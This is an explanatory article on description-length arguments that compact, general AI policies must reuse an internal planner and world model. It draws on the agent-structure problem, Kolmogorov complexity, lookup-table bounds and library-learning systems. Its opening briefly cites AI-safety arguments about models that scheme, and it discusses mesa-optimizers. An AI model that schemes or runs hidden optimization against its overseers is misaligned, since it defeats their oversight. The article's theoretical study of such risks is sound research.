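# Description-length arguments that general policies must reuse an internal planner and world model

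## The argument and the terms it uses

A description-length argument is an inference from a thing's size in bits to its structure. In artificial intelligence, the thing is usually a decision-making system. If such a system does well on a very large number of tasks but can be written down in a modest number of bits, it has no room for a separate answer to every situation. The further claim is that the system must consist of parts it reuses, above all a planner, which works out what to do, and a world model, which predicts what would happen.

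This claim is one attempt to answer a wider question, which LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place, calls the *Agent-Structure Problem*. Its topic page defines the problem as the question of whether systems that behave like agents necessarily have an internal structure that makes them agents. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) explains why people who work on AI safety care about it. Many arguments about dangerous AI models describe a type of model, such as one that schemes, and then estimate informally how likely training is to produce it. Altair would like to replace those estimates with theorems, and would find a disproof of the idea that agent-like behavior implies agent structure as exciting as a proof. He says the idea is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined most of the objects in it.

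### Policies, tasks and their parts

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed, and its goal if it receives one, to an action. The environment is whatever the policy acts on. Altair uses a common textbook set-up in which the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action, and the environment then changes state and returns the next observation. A task is an environment together with a goal or a measure of success, so winning at chess and losing as fast as possible are different tasks.

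*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses a very simple formal setting in which the environment has n states and the policy observes the exact state and chooses among m actions. A policy is then a function from states to actions, so there are mⁿ possible policies. With three states and two actions, there are eight.

A function of this sort has no internal structure. As Agre and Horswill put it in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), a policy specifies what an agent does in each state and not how the agent does it. Two programs can have the same policy even if one looks up each action in a list and the other calculates it. To discuss a policy's size or parts, one must therefore choose a particular program or network that carries it out. Altair accordingly wants a class of policies in which each member has a structure as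 well as a behaviour.

A world model is information inside a policy that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Harwood and colleagues note that such models are normally partial or imperfect. With a perfect model and unlimited computation, a system could predict the outcome of every possible action and choose the best one. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a world model and returns actions. In a route-finding app, the map is a world model and the path-finding routine is a planner, and the app uses both for every destination.

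That last feature makes them components, meaning separable parts of a policy that several tasks use. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) suggests that "separable" might mean that the search process is a subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system only through a fixed interface, and that the world model is a data structure the search process can query. This is a demanding standard. A commenter on the post described an agent that keeps revising a plan against sampled world models without ever storing a best one. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with separate components, though generally with more computation, and a person reading its machine code might find it very hard to tell modelling from planning. Such an agent uses information about the world but has no distinct world-model component. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much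 information about the environment an optimal policy carries, but make no claim about the form that information takes.

### Measuring size in bits

The number of bits in a description depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

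A program that prints a million zeros needs a loop, which has a small fixed length, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits in a code that marks its own end. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and an instruction to print it. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs are shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the binary strings of length n can have such a program. With n at a million and k at 20, the chance that the coin-toss record has a program shorter than 999,980 bits is below one in a million.

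Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, C, which depends on the two languages and not on x. This is because the shortest Java program for x can be turned into a LISP program for x by adding a Java compiler written in LISP, and the compiler's length is the same for every x. The constant becomes negligible for strings that grow without limit, but it can matter a good deal for a single policy of moderate size. If the language has a built-in planner, the policy's program can use it with very little code; otherwise the program must include the whole planner.

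Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If y is a record of a million fair coin tosses and x is the same record backwards, K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of a short program that reverses a string. Conditional complexity makes precise the idea that someone with a good policy for one task needs only a little more information to get a good policy for another.

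No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a short program could take a number m, run through the integers in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. If that program is c bits long, and m takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits to write, the integer has a description of about 2 log₂ m + c bits. If c is 1,000 and m is 2,000, a description of about 1,022 bits produces an integer whose shortest description should be at least 2,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Grünwald and Vitányi add that ordinary compression software gives workable estimates of K for many kinds of data, but these estimates are upper bounds. A short program for a policy proves that the policy has a short description, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. The argument about planners needs some of this missing ability to rule out short programs, because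 concluding that every compact, competent policy contains a planner requires showing that no compact policy without one is competent.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The policy has a limited size: it fits in some number of bits, L.
2. It succeeds in more situations than a lookup table of L bits could hold. (A lookup table stores a separate entry for each input and its output.)
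3. It therefore exploits regularities, so that one piece of the policy yields the right action in many situations.
4. Some regularities are common to many tasks, and the policy stores each of these once, as a component that all those tasks use.
5. The components are a planner and a world model.

The argument can fail at any of these points. The size limit may be so loose that it excludes nothing. There may also be too few situations. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a small table can cover the whole game, and an observer can't infer from perfect play how the player works. The inference that a policy must exploit regularities follows almost from counting alone, but those regularities may be too simple to support the rest of the argument. Where one fixed action nearly always succeeds, a policy can exploit that regularity by always taking the action, and such a policy has hardly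 any parts to share.

Common regularities do not guarantee shared components, because a limit on a policy's size does not require the policy to be as short as possible. If the limit leaves room, a policy can store five copies of the same routine. Even a shared component may be neither a planner nor a world model. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where success means reaching the end. Following the left-hand wall is a very short rule that solves all of them without a map or any comparison of routes.

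### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Eric Baum gave an early version of the argument in *What is Thought?* (2004). He started from the learning-theory result that a compact program agreeing with enough examples of a concept tends to be right about new examples too. He extended this to the whole mind, conjecturing that meaning results from finding a compact enough program that behaves effectively in the world. Such a program, he wrote, "can only be compact by virtue of code reuse", which he took to mean a division into interacting modules that capture real concepts. Reuse is possible because the world has compact structure to exploit. Baum pointed to chess and Go, which have short rules but enormous numbers of positions.

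Two features of Baum's account limit its support for the five steps. First, he located the compact program in the DNA rather than the brain, treating the genome as source code and the brain as what runs. The pressure for shortness therefore acts on the genome, and a large brain grown from a short genome need not be compact in any other sense. Second, his modules are concepts in general, with no special place for planning. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) does include both a planner and a world model, since every module works on a shared simulation of its domain and any module can call the planner. But Baum proposed building those parts in rather than deriving them from a limit on length. The paper's best support for the argument is its observation that a few lines of search code in a chess program can accurately value a huge number of positions.

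Later writers quote a passage from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves run an optimization process, for example by predicting the results of possible plans and choosing among them. It argues that some tasks take a very complex policy to do well, while training methods generally favor simpler learned algorithms, so training will tend to favor a compressed policy. One way to compress a policy is to use general features of the task instead of memorizing the right output for each input. A mesa-optimizer does this, because training has to encode how to search for the policy but can leave out the policy's details. The paper names model size as one source of the pressure to compress, since it puts a hard limit on the complexity of what the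 model can represent.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a system that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the path has 10,000 two-way turns in no particular pattern, writing it out takes 10,000 bits. A general path-finding routine of 400 characters, at eight bits each, takes 3,200 bits. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after seeing only one. They also give an example where compression doesn't help, a classifier trained on random noise.

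The maze example supports only part of the five-step conclusion. The maze is given as input, so the short program contains a planner but no stored map. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimizer may need less information about its environment in advance because it can discover the important features while running. They also describe search more cautiously, as one way to compress a policy, whereas Baum held that a program can be compact only through reuse.

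In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote that paper, asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. His question covers behaviour of any origin, and compression is only one possible way to answer it. Wentworth (2022) argued from compression in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He argued that a system that meets a wide variety of problems in training needs generality to do well, and that compactness then favours a few general pieces over many specialized ones.

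Wentworth gave two further reasons to expect reuse. The first is that planning is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a routine that accepts any start and end point can call itself, which makes it useful even for a single task. The second is that rules of thumb tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a crowded calendar benefits from picking a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a shopping trip. Many goals can therefore draw on the same rules, though these rules need not form a model that predicts what actions do.

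The only conclusion proved so far is much weaker. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and measures how fast their total success grows as the environment gets larger. A finite table with a default action for all other inputs eventually does no better, in growth rate, than the default action alone. Any policy whose success grows faster than that of every default action is therefore not a table, and its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops. A loop lets the automaton treat infinitely many inputs alike, which is a regularity in the sense of the third step but far less structure than a planner.

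### Two meanings of "search"

Much of the disagreement over the argument depends on what "search" means. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) uses the word narrowly, to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like the process. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero clearly searches when it looks ahead, since it considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move, whereas a thermostat clearly does not.

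Wentworth uses "search" more broadly, to mean any process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves it, however it finds the plan. He points out that people planning a shopping trip mostly reason about constraints such as free time and frozen food, and seldom generate whole plans to compare. This counts as search by his definition, but Vendrov calls that kind of reasoning "not very search-like".

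Gauss-Jordan elimination solves any system of linear equations by a fixed sequence of operations, without trying candidate solutions. Vendrov observes that the broad definition of search seems to include this method, but thinks it strange to call it a search algorithm. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, made the same complaint about inverting a matrix to fit a line to data. Another participant objected that the broad definition seems to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. *Searching for Search* (2022) reports similar disagreement over whether natural selection counts as search.

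On the broad meaning, the planning half of the conclusion follows almost directly from the premises. A policy that receives a goal from a wide class and acts to achieve it is already, as a whole, taking in problems and returning solutions. Saying that it performs search in Wentworth's sense therefore adds little to saying that it is competent, and counting bits contributes hardly anything to the conclusion. The claim that a separable part of the policy does the planning, and that many tasks share that part, could still be informative, which is why the interface that Wentworth asks for matters so much.

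The narrow meaning yields a falsifiable prediction about mechanism. The policy should contain representations of alternative actions or plans, a process that scores them, and a choice that depends on the scores. Hubinger and colleagues similarly define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Vendrov nevertheless believes that Hubinger means something closer to Wentworth's meaning. Compression alone gives weaker support to the narrow claim, since a short general method such as elimination can work without considering candidates. The narrow claim also faces Vendrov's main objection, that evaluating candidates takes computation and memory that a network with a fixed budget could have used to run a better policy.

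## Why a policy of limited size cannot be a lookup table

The second and third steps of the argument compare a policy's size with the size of a lookup table that reproduces its behaviour. If a policy receives one of 10 possible observations at each time step and responds with one of 4 actions, it may have seen any of 10¹² observation sequences by the twelfth step. The table can leave out past actions, because a policy without randomness always takes the same actions after the same observations. It still needs an entry for each sequence, and each entry needs two bits to specify one of four actions, so the entries for the twelfth step take 2 trillion bits. Entries for the eleven earlier steps bring the total to about 2.2 trillion bits. Each further step multiplies the table's size by ten.

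Like records of coin tosses, almost all possible lookup tables have no description much shorter than themselves. A policy that fits in 10 million bits therefore belongs to a tiny minority of all possible policies. In this argument, a policy "exploits a regularity" only in the sense that it has a description shorter than its table.

A competent policy can need fewer entries than the full table contains. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy encounters only one sequence of observations, so twelve entries cover everything it will do there. A thousand such environments need at most 12,000 entries. The policy needs close to the full table only if it meets so many environments, or so much randomness within them, that most of the sequences can occur, and if a wrong action would usually reduce its performance.

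### What a network can store

The policies at issue are mostly neural networks, whose size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A parameter written in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, and in practice it holds far less. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens can't be predicted from one another, so a trained network can compress a training sequence only if it has stored information about that sequence. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best possible parameters.

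Newer measurements vary more widely. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000 (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen network, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 in small networks that had to learn one random label per input (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*).

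*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks required to recall random facts perfectly stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets. It also reports that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This doesn't show that a small network can hold a large lookup table, because the result leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word or entity. The embedding table grew in proportion to the number of facts, and in the largest experiment it contained 99% of the parameters. The other 4,617 parameters alone would have had to hold about 150 bits each to store all the facts.

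At these rates, the twelve-step table would need between about 560 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. If the measured rates hold at that scale, a size limit set by today's large models would not rule out a table for this task. That is a large extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks of at most about 20 million parameters. But a thirteen-step table would not fit in the model even at the highest of these rates, because it would take 22 trillion bits and the model could store only about 11 trillion. A twenty-step table would fill about 20 million models of that size.

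### Block's machine and Shieber's reply

The philosopher Ned Block described such a lookup table in 1981, long before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. His imagined machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and types the next line. Block argued that the machine would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent.

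Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while physics limits how much information any machine can hold. A machine that keeps up a long enough conversation therefore can't be Block's, and Shieber took its success as strong evidence of intelligence. *GAZP vs. GLUT* illustrates the growth with a conversation of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in a vocabulary of 850 words, which allows about 10⁵⁸⁶ word sequences. Most are nonsense, but even if only two words made sense at each point, about 10⁶⁰ conversations would remain.

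The description-length argument has the same form as Shieber's, but it is used to infer a planner and a world model rather than intelligence. In both cases, ruling out a lookup table does not establish what the machine does instead.

### The smallest possible table

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a research fellowship that Altair ran, derives a test that can rule out a lookup table when a program's length is known. An observer gives inputs to a black box and compares its outputs with those of some function. A table can reproduce any finite record of correct answers, but it must get longer with every input it covers, whereas a program that calculates the function stays the same length. Once the correct answers would take up more space than the whole program, the program can't be a table.

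To make this exact, suppose that the table has m cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs, and that string number i appears in nᵢ of them. The table can replace each string with a codeword of lᵢ bits and leave a fixed routine to decode it. The codewords can't all be short. For a reader to tell where one ends and the next begins without separators, they must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

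Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

A one-bit codeword thus uses up half of the available total, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. The table's length, Σ nᵢlᵢ, is smallest when each string's share of that total equals its share of the cells, so that 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/m. Each codeword is then log₂(m/nᵢ) bits long, which gives

smallest table = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

If N inputs and N outputs are all different, m is 2N and every nᵢ is 1, so the smallest table takes 2N log₂(2N) bits. That is 998 bits for 70 inputs and 1,015 for 71, so a 1,000-bit program that answers 71 inputs correctly is not a table. The post's example is a million-bit program that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. About 31,500 correct answers are enough to show that it is not a table.

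A real table would be longer than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out the routine that searches and decodes the table. But the bound depends on the post's definition of a table, which must store a representation of every input and every output. The twelve-step table stores only outputs, since an entry's position shows which history it belongs to. For a table of that kind with N different outputs, the same reasoning gives N log₂ N bits, and the 1,000-bit program would have to answer 141 inputs rather than 71. The difference is greater for a policy, which has few outputs to choose from. If the four actions were equally common, storing the inputs too would increase the size of the 10¹² entries from 2 trillion bits to about 44 trillion.

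### Programs that are partly tables

Commenters on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* doubted that there is a sharp distinction between looking up an answer and calculating it. One described a program that reduces its input to a remainder and then looks up the result. Another raised hashing, in which a formula converts any input into a row number, so a small table returns something for every input.

One reply is that these programs use tables but are not just tables. For example, a program can square the last digit of a whole number by calculating that digit and looking up its square in a ten-row table. This works for every whole number because the calculation reflects a fact about the function, which is that its output depends only on the last digit. The same reply applies to hashing, provided that the answers are correct. Two inputs sent to the same row get the same output, which is right only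 if the function also gives them the same output.

The commenter who raised hashing suggested counting distinct outputs instead, since a table needs a row for each output wherever the table is in the program. The author agreed that this number limits any attempt to rule out tables everywhere in a program. The limit is serious for policies. A policy with four actions has only four distinct outputs, so the count can never rule out a four-row table at the end of some other calculation.

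A further example in the comments, directly relevant to planning, is a program that can check an answer but cannot calculate one directly, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. This is search in the narrow sense, and the program can be very short. The size bound shows that the program is not a table, but doesn't distinguish it from one that calculates the answer directly. Another commenter argued that *which* algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than whether it is a table, and that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup. The author defended the distinction by arguing that a table too small for all possible inputs must eventually behave differently from a program that calculates the function, but concluded that there was no substantive disagreement with the commenter.

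### Capping the length of a policy

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair starts with a class of policies, runs each in every environment and keeps those that perform well enough. Lookup tables can pass this test, because a table could reproduce the behaviour of any policy that performs well. He therefore also discards every policy whose description is longer than a chosen limit. If a discarded table's behaviour can be compressed, a shorter policy with the same behaviour may remain, with whatever structure the compression gives it.

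A ten-line program can do little, and too low a limit would exclude every policy. Altair therefore keeps the limit at or above the length of some policy that he counts as an agent, meaning one with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

Suppose that such an agent takes 10 million bits. With ten observations and four actions, a lookup table for six time steps takes 2.2 million bits, so any size limit that allows the agent also allows the table. A table for seven steps takes 22 million bits, so a limit between 10 million and 22 million bits allows the agent but rules out the table. For twelve steps, any limit from 10 million bits to just under 2.2 trillion does the same.

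Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum agent structure a policy could have, based on its length, running time and shortfall from ideal performance. But a length limit that allows an agent also allows other kinds of policies. A large collection of shallow circuits, each handling one kind of situation, might fit within 10 million bits and perform well enough to stay in the class. If it fits, only the performance requirement could exclude it, and counting bits doesn't show that it would.

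### Growth instead of a cap

Altair also suggests testing policies in a larger class of environments, where a finite table would run out of rows. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* uses this approach to prove its result about loops, in an environment that grows by layers, each adding new states and goals. A policy's performance in an environment of a given size is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of starting state and goal. A large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance at any one environment size, so the theorem is about how fast performance grows as layers are added.

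The proof first considers tables in which each row belongs to a particular starting state and goal. A finite table covers only finitely many of these combinations. For every other combination, the policy takes its default action at every step. It can therefore outperform a policy that always takes that action by at most a fixed amount.

A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy must choose at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. Otherwise it would choose the same action for all but finitely many inputs, and a table with a default action could do the same. An automaton has finitely many states, so a long enough input must return it to an earlier state, forming a loop. Applying this to each of the two actions gives two loops. A table's automaton already has one loop, at the state it stays in after the table's rows run out. Under the post's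 generous way of counting, a single ring of states counts as two loops if it includes states with different actions.

A very simple policy can meet the theorem's condition. In one example, a walker must alternate left and right steps to avoid falling, and each new layer of the environment adds a flag one pace farther away. A walker that always steps with the same foot reaches at most the first flag, while one that alternates reaches them all. A two-state automaton can alternate by tracking only whether it has taken an odd or even number of steps. It has no map and compares no options, and its steps don't depend on which flag is the goal. The post suggests looking for stronger assumptions about the environment that would require something like a world model or a search process.

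### Which regularity a policy uses

Trained networks sometimes succeed with fewer parameters than a lookup table would need. Song and Ye trained networks on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, storing the training answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the storage rate they measured. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right, including the problems held back from training, had slightly fewer parameters. If the measured rate is accurate, these networks must have used some regularity of division. But some networks with far more capacity than the table required also generalized without memorizing first, so limited capacity is not the only reason a network finds a regularity.

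Basareh and colleagues tested simpler regularities. Some of their datasets contained only symmetric facts, such as who is whose sibling. Others contained facts that followed from two other facts. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Ann is Carol's grandmother. With 360 or more facts, networks could memorize these datasets with less width than random facts required. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so a regularity in the data doesn't guarantee that training will exploit it.

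None of these networks had anything to plan. Counting can show that a policy reuses its parts, and roughly how much. If the twelve-step policy fits in 10 million bits and matches a full table, each bit must account for more than 100,000 entries on average. That average would be the same for a planner with a world model as for a fixed rule of equal length.

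## When a shared planner and world model make a policy shorter

A planner and a world model can make a policy compact because a program needs to contain each of them only once, however many goals it serves. Suppose that a planner P, given a world model M and a goal gᵢ, produces the policy πᵢ. One program can then hold P, M and a list of n goals, and run the planner on each goal in turn. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

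K(π₁, …, πₙ) ≤ K(P) + K(M) + K(g₁) + … + K(gₙ) + K(n) + c

The last two terms are small. K(n) is the number of bits needed to state how many goals there are, and c is the length of the instructions that connect the parts, which doesn't grow with the number of goals. If the planner gets some actions wrong, the program can include a list of corrections, which makes it longer.

Writing the same policies separately takes K(π₁) + … + K(πₙ) bits, so each new goal adds the length of a whole policy. In the shared program, a new goal adds only the length of its description. The planner and world model take a fixed number of bits, so the shared program is shorter than the separate policies once there are enough goals.

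### A city with 1,000 junctions

A city with 1,000 junctions where four roads meet at each one has 2,000 roads, because each road has two ends. A driver at one junction who wants to reach another must choose one of four roads, and recording the right choice takes two bits. There are 1,000 × 999 pairs of a current junction and a destination, so a table with the next turn for every pair takes 1,998,000 bits.

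The driver could instead carry a map and work out each turn. Identifying one of 1,000 junctions takes about 10 bits, so a road between two junctions takes 20 bits and the whole map takes 40,000. Breadth-first search can find the shortest routes by spreading outward from the destination one road at a time and recording, for each junction it reaches, which road leads back. Allowing 250 characters of code for this search, or 2,000 bits, brings the total to 42,000 bits, about 2% of the table. The map accounts for nearly all of that. The driver's program is shorter but slower, because it must run a search where the table needs a single lookup.

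With only one destination, the table shrinks to 1,998 bits, two for each of the other 999 junctions. The map alone is 20 times as long.

| Destinations | A table for each (bits) | Map, search and list of destinations (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,998 | 42,010 |
| 21 | 41,958 | 42,210 |
| 22 | 43,956 | 42,220 |
| 100 | 199,800 | 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 52,000 |

Splitting the policy into a map and a search therefore makes it shorter when there are 22 or more destinations. A policy that receives its destination as input doesn't need the list, so 42,000 bits are enough for the whole city.

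The figure of 22 depends on the code. A list of 2,000 roads also records their order, which the driver doesn't need. A code that left out the order would save about 19,000 bits, and factoring would then make the policy shorter for 12 or more destinations.

### When the map comes with the task

If the policy receives the map as input, it has to store only the search. That takes 2,000 bits plus 10 for the destination, which is almost the same as the table for one destination and about half as much as the tables for two.

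In the long maze described by Hubinger and colleagues, the 3,200-bit path-finding routine makes the policy shorter within a single task, though a list of the turns would be shorter still if the maze had fewer than 3,200 of them. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest where the details of a task vary widely but its high-level features stay the same. Their examples are chess, Go and shogi, in which the same strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works well from every position.

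### What it costs to share a part

The same accounting applies to any repeated piece of a program. Suppose that a fragment of L bits occurs n times, which takes nL bits. The program could instead define the fragment once, at a cost of L bits plus d bits to give it a name, and then call it n times at c bits per call. The saving is

nL − (L + d + nc) = (n − 1)L − nc − d

With L at 100 bits, c at 10 and d at 20, naming a fragment that occurs once adds 30 bits, and naming one that occurs twice saves 60. A 12-bit fragment must occur 17 times before naming it saves anything, and naming a fragment no longer than its own call never saves bits. *SkillZip* (2026) uses this principle to shorten the written instructions that AI agents follow, but it keeps identical instructions separate if they apply under incompatible conditions.

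The saving is relative to repeating the same fragment, which may not be the shortest alternative. In the city, sharing one copy of the map and the search between two destinations would save nearly 42,000 bits compared with storing two copies. But two tables, one for each destination, take only 3,996 bits. Sharing the map and the search makes the policy shorter than using tables only when there are at least twenty-two destinations.

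### Programs that build their own libraries

Programmers follow the reuse rule informally when they move repeated code into a function. Library learning automates this. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, often given as examples of inputs and outputs. It repeats three phases:

1. In the waking phase, it searches for a program that solves each task, starting with the programs that a neural network rates as most likely.
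2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that the solutions have in common. It adds a fragment to its library if this reduces the length of the library plus the total length of the programs written with it.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network on solved tasks and on new problems made from random library programs.

The abstraction phase reduces a quantity that has the same form as the factoring inequality. The library corresponds to the planner and world model, and the short programs written with it correspond to the goals.

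Programs can share structure that isn't visible in their code. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may look quite different if both use only basic operations. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms before comparing them. In this example there were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, and some exposed a shared operation that applies any given function to every element of a list.

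Later library routines build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program makes five function calls but would make 32 if written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition within ten minutes before learning, and 79.6% afterwards. It also solved more new tasks than versions that added whole solutions to the library without compressing them.

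DreamCoder's results are good evidence that compression can find reusable parts and that these parts help with new tasks, but not that compression produces a planner, because the program search, the part of DreamCoder most like a planner, was there from the start. The routines it learned include list operations, drawing patterns, ways of building block towers, and a general inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electric force.

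*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, a tool that made the search for fragments much faster. Stitch scores a fragment by how much it shortens the programs, minus the fragment's own length. In one example, three short programs contain the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). The best shared function is 3 + a × b, where a and b are blanks. If every number, operator and variable counts as one symbol, each use replaces three symbols with one name, so the three uses save six symbols. The definition takes five, so the net saving is one. The reuse rule gives the same answer, with L = 3, n = 3, c = 1 and d = 2 for the two blanks.

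Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills in one symbol at a time. Adding a symbol can never increase the number of places where the pattern fits, so the total size of the code at those places limits what any completed version could save. Stitch abandons a pattern once this limit falls below the best saving found so far. It ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and compressed programs about as well or better. But Stitch on its own compares only the form of the code, so it would not detect that 2 × 8, 7 × 2 and a bit shift that doubles 3 are all cases of doubling.

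More recently, *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ordinary software. Its system, Librarian, groups programs with similar structure and uses a language model to propose several ways to rewrite each group around shared functions. It keeps the version with the shortest description among those that pass at least as many tests as the original code. On ten collections of 30 competition programs, Librarian reduced the description length by 47%, and the share of tests passed rose by about 6 percentage points to 91%. Each library function served about five programs on average, but 38% of the functions had only one use, so a large overall reduction doesn't mean that every part of the result is shared. By the reuse rule, a function with one use adds more length than it removes.

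*Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan et al., 2026) found even more uneven reuse. Its language-model agents wrote programs to operate simulated apps, and the system saved components of the successful programs for later use. On the harder scenarios, this raised the success rate of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 82.0% to 97.8%. Two general components, one of which fetches the user's login details, served an average of 64.5 scenarios each, while the 638 newly learned ones served an average of 1.4. The language model did the planning, and the system selected components by their usefulness rather than by a measure of length.

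The parts worth storing also depend on the tasks the program has to cover. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, asked 60 people to build a series of geometric patterns and let them save any intermediate shape for later use. In one of the two experiments, each group of four consecutive patterns shared a hidden shape. The shapes people saved compressed the whole series better than those chosen by a DreamCoder-style rule, which considered only the patterns seen so far. The paper also proves that finding even the single best fragment to share is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. A learning process that favors short programs may therefore settle for a library that is far from the shortest.

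### Skills found by compression

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, offers a closer comparison because its programs are policies. In 1995, Thrun and Schwartz, in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that looks for skills, meaning partial policies that several tasks can share. Each skill covers some of the states and prescribes one action in each. The algorithm minimizes

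performance loss + η × description length

where η sets how much performance it will give up for a shorter description. If an action takes one byte, separate tables for all tasks take one byte for every combination of task and state. A skill that covers m states and serves t tasks replaces tm bytes with m, saving (t − 1)m. This is the reuse rule with no charge for names or calls, since the measure leaves out the cost of recording which task uses which skill.

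Thrun and Schwartz tested the algorithm in a grid of three connected rooms, with four tasks that each started in one corner and ended in the opposite one. With two skills allowed, it found one leading to the left door and one leading to the right door, and two tasks used each. The skills stopped at the doors because the best routes separated there, and a common action would have reduced performance too much. With six skills allowed, it found one for leaving each corner, which served three tasks, and two for crossing the middle room, and the description became shorter. Finding skills could take up to ten times as long as finding nearly optimal policies without them.

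These skills fully count as components because they are separable and several tasks use them. But each is a piece of a lookup table, with no model of the rooms and no planning. Pressure for a short description had produced sharing without producing the planner or the world model that the argument concludes a general policy must reuse.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, looked for skills in recordings of behaviour. Their method, LOVE, divides each recording into stretches and assigns a skill to each stretch, so that the recording becomes a list of skills. The average length of such a list in bits is

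number of skills per recording × entropy of the skills

where the entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify one skill, given that common skills get shorter codes. LOVE minimizes this length while requiring that the skills still reproduce the recorded behaviour accurately.

The main test used 2,000 recordings of an agent collecting three objects in a set order on a grid with walls. LOVE learned skills that each walked to an object and picked it up. The points where the agent switched skills matched the actual pick-ups with an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. In longer tasks, where the agent had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end, it achieved high scores with LOVE's skills but not with the alternatives.

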